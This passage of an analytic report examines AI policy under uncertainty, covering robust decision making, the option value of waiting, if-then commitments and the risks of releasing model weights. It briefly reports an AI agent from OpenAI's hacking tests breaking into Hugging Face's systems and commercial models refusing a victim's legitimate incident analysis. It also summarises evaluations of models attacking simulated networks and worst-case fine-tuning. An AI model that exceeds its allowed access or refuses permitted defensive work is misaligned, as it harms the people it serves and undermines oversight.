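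RDM can use probabilities without requiring agreement on them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. They mapped which policy was preferable for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. An official could use this map without choosing an exact figure for either. Ana and Ben can use the range from 0.43 to 0.74 in the same way. It is a better argument for their hedge than minimax regret, because evidence that the probability lies outside the range would change the recommendation.

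Nobody yet knows whether RDM improves long-run results. The decisions it informs take decades to play out, and Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing evaluations look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* states that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique robust solution.

The current case for these methods is largely about how people argue and learn. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when events are sure to surprise both experts and decision-makers. Lempert wants analysts to use several models, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with the people who have to live with them, and believes this can repair "fractured conversations" between experts, decision-makers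 and the public. The Californian water plan supports this to some extent, since people who disagreed about the climate accepted the same plan, but they all wanted a reliable water supply. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, use a model of a lake to demonstrate tools for people who disagree even about what the problem is. Rival governments are an even harder case, because one may count the other's loss as a gain and neither is likely to share its plans in a workshop.

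### Has anyone done this for AI?

Several works on AI governance recommend these ideas. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty and calls for regulators who can act early, respond quickly to changing conditions and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) presents robust decision making (RDM) as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts. It proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, so that others could find the gaps before a crisis. *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023) outlines how analysts might simulate governments, companies and users to study unfair AI systems or threats to human survival.

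None of this amounts to running RDM. Mengesha does not test any policy in a model, and *Rebooting AI Governance* calls its outline very rough and preliminary. A full application would need a model, a definition of failure, many futures and at least one attempt to improve the policy after seeing where it fails.

Other projects have done parts of this work. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* sets out five futures to help policymakers find a course of action that would hold up under a range of conditions, but five is few by RDM's standards. Commey's 2,048 combinations for releasing model weights are much closer to the stage at which analysts test each option against many futures. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI for an analysis that would otherwise be too expensive to do at scale.

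Nobody appears to have published a complete RDM analysis of an AI policy. RAND describes the work of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which studies AI with broadly human-level abilities, as research, gaming and meetings, while its *Expert Insights* page lists water, energy and coastal resilience as areas where its researchers use RDM.

One obstacle is that there is no accepted model of how a chip control or a weight release changes the risk of catastrophe, whereas water planners had established software for simulating supply and demand. But the terrorism insurance team had no accepted model of how Congress would act either. They tried every level of compensation from nothing to full payment, and the sign of their result changed only near one end of that range. Analysts could likewise vary the speed at which China replaces foreign chips to see whether export controls help at most plausible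 speeds or only at a few.

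## Does waiting keep the choice open?

So far, Ana and Ben have had to decide once and for all. Often they could also wait, learn more and decide later. When nobody can undo a policy, waiting has a benefit that they would miss if they only compared acting with never acting. Economists call this benefit option value, the value of keeping a choice open until you know more.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict the activity. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

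The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the argument with a forest that could become farmland. Farming has a known return, but nobody yet knows whether the forest contains, say, valuable genetic information. Someone who keeps the forest for now can decide after finding out. If the forest proves valuable, they keep it and get a total of 320 instead of the 140 from clearing it. If it doesn't, they clear it and get 140 instead of 60. Clearing the forest at once rules out the 320, and committing to keep it forever risks getting only 60.

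Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model and defines option value, for someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step, as

option value = expected value of choosing after learning − expected value of choosing before learning.

The option value of waiting is never negative, because a person who learns the answer can still make the choice they would have made without it. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but it is zero if waiting brings no new information.

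### What a year's delay is worth

If someone puts the probability of the crux at 0.8, acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Suppose they can instead wait a year, learn for certain whether the crux is true, and still get 90% of the gain. They will then act only if it is true, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

Waiting is better by 3.2 in expected value. Learning the answer first removes a 20% chance of losing 20, so the option value is 4. Waiting also gives up a tenth of a gain that has an 80% chance of happening, which reduces the expected gain by 0.8.

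Waiting is worse than acting now if the delay destroys more than half the gain. Losing exactly half makes waiting worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same as acting now. Waiting is also worse if the year is unlikely to bring an answer. Someone who has learned nothing by the end of the year will act anyway, and acting then is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. With a 20% chance of learning the answer, waiting is worth 0.2 × 7.2 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 4, again the same as acting now, and with a smaller chance it is worth less.

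The table gives the value of waiting for other combinations, all to be compared with 4 for acting now.

| Share of the gain kept | Certain to learn | 50% chance | 20% chance | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 5.2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Being able to wait makes it much harder to justify acting now. Without that option, acting was the better choice if the probability that the intervention helps was above 2/3. If a year's wait is certain to resolve the question and preserves 90% of the gain, acting now is best only above about 0.95. Without the option to wait, Ben, at 0.7, would have acted for an expected gain of 1, and Ana, at 0.6, would have refused. Waiting raises their expected gains to 6.3 and 5.4.

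All this assumes that acting is final. Suppose they could try the policy for a year and, if it failed, stop with a loss of 2 instead of 20. At a probability of 0.8, acting now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, slightly more than waiting. With these numbers, a trial beats waiting whenever a failed trial would lose less than 4. In the AI cases, stopping a policy would not undo all its effects. Nobody can recall published weights. A government can lift a chip control, but the factories a rival built in response will remain.

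Option value can also be small compared with the ordinary gains and losses. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Waiting can also have effects that nobody can undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on installing pollution filters, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years and damage to ecosystems can be permanent, so there is also a reason to act now.

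In the basic version of Pindyck's model, a government can eliminate emissions at a cost it can never recover, and the harm from pollution changes unpredictably. The more uncertain the future harm, the worse pollution has to become before the government should act. Pindyck also describes a model by Kolstad in which the pollution is permanent. If cutting emissions has no unrecoverable cost, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start. If some of the cost is unrecoverable, uncertainty can be a reason to pollute either more or less at the start, so it is not by itself an argument for delay.

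A rival could also close off the choice by moving during the year, leaving a value of 0. For the person at 0.8, waiting is then worth 7.2 multiplied by the chance that the rival does not move, so acting now is better once the chance of a move exceeds 44%. If the rival's move would also do harm worth 10, and acting now would prevent it, a 19% chance of a move is enough to make acting now better.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives an example of such a deadline. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations could deploy a comparable model widely by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to strengthen its computer defences. A government that spent those months studying whether the threat was real would have learned the answer too late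 to act on it.

Institutions are slow to build as well. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, recalls that governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He expects there to be far less time with AI.

Suppose an unprepared government takes so long to set up an agency that it keeps only 40% of the gain. Even if it is certain to learn the answer, waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than acting now. If spending 1 on preparation brings that share back to 90%, waiting is worth 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. With these numbers, preparing is better than waiting unprepared for anyone who gives the crux a probability above 0.2, including many people who would oppose the policy itself. Two proposals from 2026 apply this reasoning to AI.

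### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building up their ability to regulate competently later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may well arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
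- A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

Several of their measures would give governments more information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately to a government agency. Independent auditors would later check that companies follow their own safety policies. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without losing their jobs, even if the company had broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, recruit more technical experts and set voluntary security standards to prevent the theft of model weights.

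Other decisions keep legal choices open. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped US states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the provision because there was no federal law to replace the state ones and because Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, would have found the ban hard to reverse.

They claim that their programme would place "only negligible burdens on AI companies" and barely affect innovation, but they support this with examples rather than an estimate. They say that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Audits would be more of a burden, though some AI companies have asked for them. The claim is convincing for reporting, but less so for the whole programme, because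 nobody has settled its details.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money on these measures. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would repay its cost a thousand times over. But if the measure also had a 5% chance of making things worse by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero before counting the cost. Winter and Bullock limit the argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, so it applies only after someone has settled whether a measure would help or harm.

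Winter and Bullock's approach also treats continued AI development as the default. Someone who believes that each more powerful model brings an irreversible danger closer would not call this waiting. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, since authoritarian states would keep developing AI, and that powerful AI could prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. They acknowledge relying on a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They argue that people who want a ban on advanced AI should support their measures anyway, because a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

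### The 23 recommendations

IFP's report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, addresses a narrower danger, that AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI. It responds to the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", in which AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow such research. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be.

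Under IFP's definition of pacing, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to either spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster under pacing than it does today. IFP says the government should prepare for pacing, but does not claim that current conditions justify it.

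In IFP's view, anything the government does in the near term should meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
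- It does not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

The 23 recommendations cover seven areas. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. It would also give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that evaluates advanced models. CAISI would write guidelines for managing sudden jumps in ability, and a consortium of government and industry would develop ways to verify how data centres use their chips. The government would also invest in defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, extend the American lead over China, and discuss risk guidelines with the Chinese government.

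Verification is the clearest example of option value on the list. If two countries wanted a reliable agreement on AI today, they would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Better tools could let them limit only the most dangerous research. One idea is to measure a data centre's electricity use, which follows a different pattern when a company trains a model than when it runs one, though the company might be able to disguise this. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. If the tools prove unnecessary, most of the loss is the money spent on them.

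Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomed the recommendations and compared current AI development to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to carry out any slowdown.

### Are the recommendations low-regret?

The label "low-regret" comes from *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, a shorter version of IFP's report by some of its authors. A measure is low-regret if nobody will much regret taking it, whatever turns out to be true. More money for CAISI seems to qualify, as do many of the defences against pandemics, which would also be useful against natural diseases.

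Powers created for later use are harder to classify, because their value depends on the government using them well, and it might not. Suppose someone thinks the crux has a 0.3 probability of being true and could give the government the power to impose the policy once it has learned the answer. If the government will use the power only when the crux is true, the power is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. But if there is more than about a 19% chance that the government would impose the policy even after learning that the crux is false, it is better not to create the power.

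Winter and Bullock accept that regulators may be too eager to use new tools, and say that elected politicians should supervise the regulators. They add that most of their measures gather information and do not let officials compel anyone to change a model. They left out broader emergency powers for this reason. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, where they think the government appears to be abusing emergency powers to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they concede that a government might need to do the same things quickly in a real emergency. They suggest letting officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

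This answer is good for reporting rules and whistleblower protection, but weaker for measures that give agencies more discretion. IFP relies mainly on its criterion about misuse as a safeguard, but does not score each of the 23 recommendations against the five criteria. Fist and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments may regulate badly.

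Chip controls fit the label worst. IFP wants Congress to restrict sales of an important type of chipmaking machine to all of China. It also wants to end sales of powerful American chips to China, stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. According to IFP, the United States has about ten times China's computing power for AI. Tighter controls could raise that to well over a hundred times and add several months to the American lead, which is now about eight months.

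IFP judges measures by whether they would still be worthwhile if automated research proved harmless. But whether chip controls help or harm also depends on whether they slow China down or push it to build a stronger industry of its own. If they backfire, they could cause large regret whatever happens with automated research. IFP describes the existing controls on chipmaking equipment as highly effective and does not answer the argument that controls backfire. Its evidence may turn out to be right, but listing chip controls with safer measures does not make them low-regret while their effect is disputed.

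The plan also has a tension between extending the American lead and moving resources away from ever more capable models. A reader asked how the two fit together after Fist and Khan made the case for pacing in an earlier post. IFP argues in its report that a longer lead would allow American companies to spend more of their computing power on safety research and commercial products. It would, but none of the 23 recommendations requires them to do so, and they could use the extra time to race one another.

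### If-then commitments

Preparation does not settle when to act. An if-then commitment specifies in advance which finding will trigger which action. For example, a company might agree that if a model passes a certain test of its ability to help make biological weapons, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards.

Such commitments suit people who disagree about probabilities. Ana and Ben would make the same choice as each other after either result of the 80% study, so they can agree in advance to act if the result is favourable and abstain if it is unfavourable. IFP hopes for similar agreement on pacing, since someone who doubts that AI research will ever accelerate dangerously should expect a rule about dangerous acceleration to impose very little burden.

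But under an if-then rule, nothing happens unless the trigger fires. With a perfect trigger, the rule is worth 7.2 to the person at 0.8. If the trigger never gives a false alarm but misses 45% of the cases in which the crux is true, the rule is worth 0.55 × 7.2, or just under 4, and acting immediately would be slightly better.

Triggers for AI are hard to measure. One of IFP's illustrative thresholds is a rate of improvement in AI abilities. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had put progress on a faster trend, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. A rule that depended on acceleration might have taken effect under one measure but not the other. Outsiders may also lack the data to check. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that evidence about automated research came almost entirely from what companies chose to disclose,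 and that the new transparency laws did not focus on such research.

An easily measured trigger may track the wrong thing. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, probably to reassure small companies that the law would not apply to them. The governor vetoed it. Within months, as Winter and Bullock recount, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the world's best reasoning models. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of which models a law covers, which is faster than passing a new law but gives unelected officials more power.

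The action can go out of date too. According to Watney, two or three years ago AI safety researchers generally wanted developers to include AI safety research in a model's training data, so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. Many now want developers to leave it out, because it could teach a model to evade safeguards. If developers had committed back then to adding this research whenever a model reached some level of ability, they would now have to do what many of these researchers advise against.

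Governments can reduce these problems by reviewing triggers on a fixed schedule and using more than one measure. They also have to decide how binding the planned response should be. In IFP's proposal, crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources away from automated research. This protects against a badly chosen threshold, but Ana and Ben would have to decide whether to act after the danger had appeared, when they might have only weeks to do so.

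## Does releasing model weights help or harm?

Supporters of releasing model weights say it lets everyone build defences, and opponents say it arms criminals. One release can do both, and whether it helps or harms overall depends mainly on whether withholding the weights would delay attackers or defenders more. The answer can differ from one AI model to the next.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. An open model that can describe a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is already on the internet. An open model can also be compared with a closed one, whose safeguards sometimes fail.

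Kapoor and colleagues would estimate marginal risk by first identifying a specific threat and the people behind it, then establishing how common the harm already is and how well existing defences work. They would then ask how much risk open models add, how easily society could defend against the added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

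The method leads to different conclusions for different harms. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular victim and there was little to stop them. Their judgment on software flaws is nearly three years old, and AI models have become far better at hacking since.

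Looking only at marginal risk can also hide how much risk builds up over successive releases. If each new open model is 3% more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after twenty releases the danger has grown by about 80%. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

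A developer that regrets a release can ask websites to stop distributing the weights, but anyone with a copy can still share it, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, though that option is worth less if attackers make better use of the delay than defenders do.

### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey's model of weight release puts numbers on the crux. A laboratory has already built an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses how to release it. The choice affects three groups:

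- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have other ways to get something comparable. They can steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, use a foreign equivalent or "distil" the model, which means training another one on its answers.
- Casual attackers can seldom do any of this, so a public release gives them almost everything they get.
- Defenders are the many scattered people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

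Sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at some average rate. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year the attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, and the defenders 50%. Publishing the weights would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. In general, by a given date a release adds

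usefulness × e^(−rate × years)

to what a group can be expected to do, where usefulness is how much the AI model helps that group. If it helps both groups equally, the release adds more to whichever group is slower to find substitutes.

A released model may not help attackers and defenders equally, though. In one of Commey's boundary cases, attackers need six months on average to find a substitute and defenders need two years. After a year, the attackers have an 86% chance of having found one, so a release adds only 0.135 units of capability for them and 0.607 for the defenders. But if the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, the attackers' gain becomes 5 × 0.135 = 0.677, slightly more than the defenders'. The attackers gain more whenever the model is more than about 4.5 times as useful for attack. Showing that withholding delays defenders more than attackers therefore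 doesn't, by itself, show that release favours defenders.

### Four policies and a threshold

Commey compares four ways to release the model:

- Under controlled access, the laboratory keeps the weights, monitors users and can cut them off.
- With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights on a date set in advance, at most two years later.
- With safeguarded open weights, the laboratory publishes at once but trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Sophisticated attackers remove this training. In the baseline it still deters 62% of casual misuse, and makes defenders 13% less effective.
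- With minimally restricted open weights, the laboratory publishes at once with few safeguards.

The window gives the selected defenders a real head start only if they have protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. In the baseline, they need about five months on average, which gives them a 72% chance of succeeding within the best window. If they needed two years and attackers only three months, they would succeed 11% of the time with a one-year window, and a longer window would barely help.

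The threshold at which immediate release starts to beat control depends partly on how much harm control avoids. Control only delays sophisticated attackers, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts and how much a delay is worth. Commey discounts the future at 35% a year, so the share of these attackers' harm that control avoids is

discount rate / (discount rate + attackers' rate) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.95) = 27%.

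Suppose sophisticated attackers would do 100 units of harm if they had the weights from the first day. In the baseline, control avoids 27 of those units. Release is then better if it helps defenders and ordinary users by over 27 units more than control does, after subtracting the added harm from casual misuse and any further losses from being unable to recall the weights. The table shows how quickly attackers would have to find a substitute for the weights for release to be better.

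| Net value of release's other effects | Release beats control if attackers' average wait is |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | never short enough |
| 10 | under 4 months |
| 25 | under 11 months |
| 50 | under 2.9 years |
| Above 100 | of any length |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, control would avoid only 5% of the attackers' harm instead of 27%. Commey holds the rate fixed in every simulation, so the results don't show how changing it would affect the ranking of the policies.

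### What the simulations found

In the fuller version of the model, which covers all four policies, a large gap between attackers and defenders is disproportionately harmful. The table shows each policy's baseline welfare (higher is better) and how often it came out best in Commey's 2,048 combinations of inputs.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Best, standard ranges | Best, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
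| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but this is not a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey imposed. The window's lead over safeguarded open weights is also small, at 0.045 units. The median gap between the best and second-best policies across the 2,048 combinations is 0.227.

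These shares, like the RAND team's count of futures in which the water plan failed, are not probabilities, because nobody has estimated how likely each combination is. In the standard column, the shares for publishing the weights within two years add up to 82%, but this doesn't mean that publishing by then has an 82% chance of being best. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide, only because the wider ranges include more extreme conditions, such as more severe casual misuse.

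With other inputs at their baseline values, minimally restricted weights are best when casual misuse is very low, because safeguards then have little to prevent. Safeguarded weights are best at moderate levels of misuse, and the defender-first window is best at higher levels. Control is best when casual misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

Two other inputs matter at least as much as the attackers' speed. As extra defenders become more productive, the share of combinations in which safeguarded open weights are the best option rises from 26.8% to 60.4%. As the general benefits of openness grow, such as privacy, competition and freedom from a single supplier, the share in which control is best falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. People who agree about attackers can still disagree about release if one of them values these benefits more.

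The model probably undervalues control in one respect, because the laboratory commits to a policy at the start and control therefore means never publishing. A real laboratory could keep control for a year, see whether attackers had found a substitute, and then decide whether to publish. The defender-first window does not capture this option, because its release date is fixed in advance.

### How far behind are open models?

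Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute. The closest public measurement is the lag between closed and open models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

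The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from February 2026 on these tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that an AI model has to attack in many steps. AISI has fewer of these networks and considers them weaker evidence. CAISI, the American evaluation office, found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older.

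If four to seven months were the attackers' average wait, control would avoid only 10% to 17% of their harm in the simple version of Commey's model. But the lag is a poor estimate of that wait, because some attackers could steal or distil a closed model sooner, and others could not run a large open model even after downloading it. Commey notes that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. The lag also does not show who benefits, since attackers and defenders can download an open model on the same day.

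The lag between open and closed models may also change after a sudden advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open models in its comparison had matched only closed models from before those jumps.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides early evidence of how quickly open models might catch up with closed ones. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. A separate test used 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, where the most serious result was running code of the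 model's own choosing. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models did it for 20 of the flaws on average. The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months. Real companies should be harder targets than the simulated network, which had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack.

The security firm Irregular found open models catching up faster on one set of long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on the set. Closed models first solved some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now has too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tasks, mainly because they were more reliable over a long operation.

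The lag also depends partly on release decisions, and it would grow if the Chinese companies stopped publishing. An American company deciding whether to publish an older model can treat Kimi K3 as a substitute that attackers already have. Moonshot had no comparable substitute to point to when it released Kimi K3, because the best open alternative was noticeably weaker. The marginal risk of releasing the leading open model can therefore be substantial, even if the risk of releasing a model behind it is small.

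### What OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI had to answer the marginal-risk question in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers made a version that was as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues report that this version generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Other open models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that even the modified model did not reach "High" in either field.

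OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models is good evidence that the release added little to what attackers could do at the time. OpenAI was judging its own product, but in one respect the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not make equally dangerous versions of the rival models and so underestimated what attackers could already get from them. However, the researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a skilled attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

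The assessment does not settle whether gpt-oss did more good than harm, because it did not measure what defenders or ordinary users gained. It also does not apply to later releases. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then need new ways to release weights safely.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

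Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models now come from China. Some people think American chip controls helped cause this. The 2026 argument about open weights has therefore become largely about Chinese companies.

Critics point first to missing safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests either. Open models can also cost less to use. At list prices, AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.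 Cheap models that refuse nothing are most useful to casual attackers, and severe casual misuse is the most common reason that control is the best policy in Commey's simulations.

American officials also dispute how the Chinese companies caught up. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Anthropic said in October that its models had been the target of industrial-scale distillation, and it introduced technical barriers. If distillation explains much of the progress, closed models are helping to produce their own substitutes, and better barriers could lengthen the Chinese companies' lag without restricting open weights.

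The best recent argument for defenders' access to open models comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. In July 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI's internal hacking tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records away from outside companies. Commey cautions that nobody has tested how often such refusals happen or how much difference GLM-5.2 made.

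The case shows that safeguards on closed models can block a victim during an attack, but it is weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone. Commey suggests that responders could instead have a vetted model on their own machines, or that providers could offer emergency access to people whose identity they have checked. These options would suit a large organisation with a security team but may not reach a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library. In Commey's baseline, access for selected defenders has only about half the reach of an open release.

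Others defend open models because they spread power. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides how it may be used, while anyone can adapt an open model to different rules. Having a variety of models also makes society less fragile, since a flaw in a model that everybody used would affect everybody at once. But they add that training a leading model remains very expensive, and that open weights are unlikely to reduce the market power of the few companies that supply advanced chips.

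Companies' commercial interests make their preferences about releasing weights an unreliable guide to what would be best for society. As Commey points out, a company that sells access to a closed model profits from restrictions on release even when they protect nobody. A company that publishes weights may be trying to undercut a competitor, while any harm from misuse falls on other people.

For the two governments, power also means national power. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, and fears that it will otherwise cede the global market to China. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who predict that American pressure on Chinese models will damage American innovation and other countries' trust in the United States. These disagreements are partly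 about who ought to lead, and measuring hacking ability would not resolve that question.

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. If China restricted releases, attackers and defenders everywhere would still have the Chinese models already published, but would get better ones more slowly.

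A foreign ban on using those models would do much less, because law-abiding companies such as Hugging Face would lose their copies but criminals and hostile states would not. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the cloud companies that rent out the hardware, since few people own 64 advanced chips. Kapoor and colleagues note that firms specialising in hosting AI models know which models their customers are running, so some monitoring is possible. It would not catch anyone who runs a smaller model at home.

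### From monitoring to exemption

In 2024 the US government chose to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. NTIA recommended this after concluding it could not tell whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Waiting was reasonable at the time, because the government could still restrict later models if the evidence pointed to greater risk.

The evidence has changed since then, and American policy has become more favourable to open weights. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain AI models in the 30 days before their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that in August officials showed companies a voluntary testing plan that exempts American open models. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models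 excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House has no plans to publish the details.

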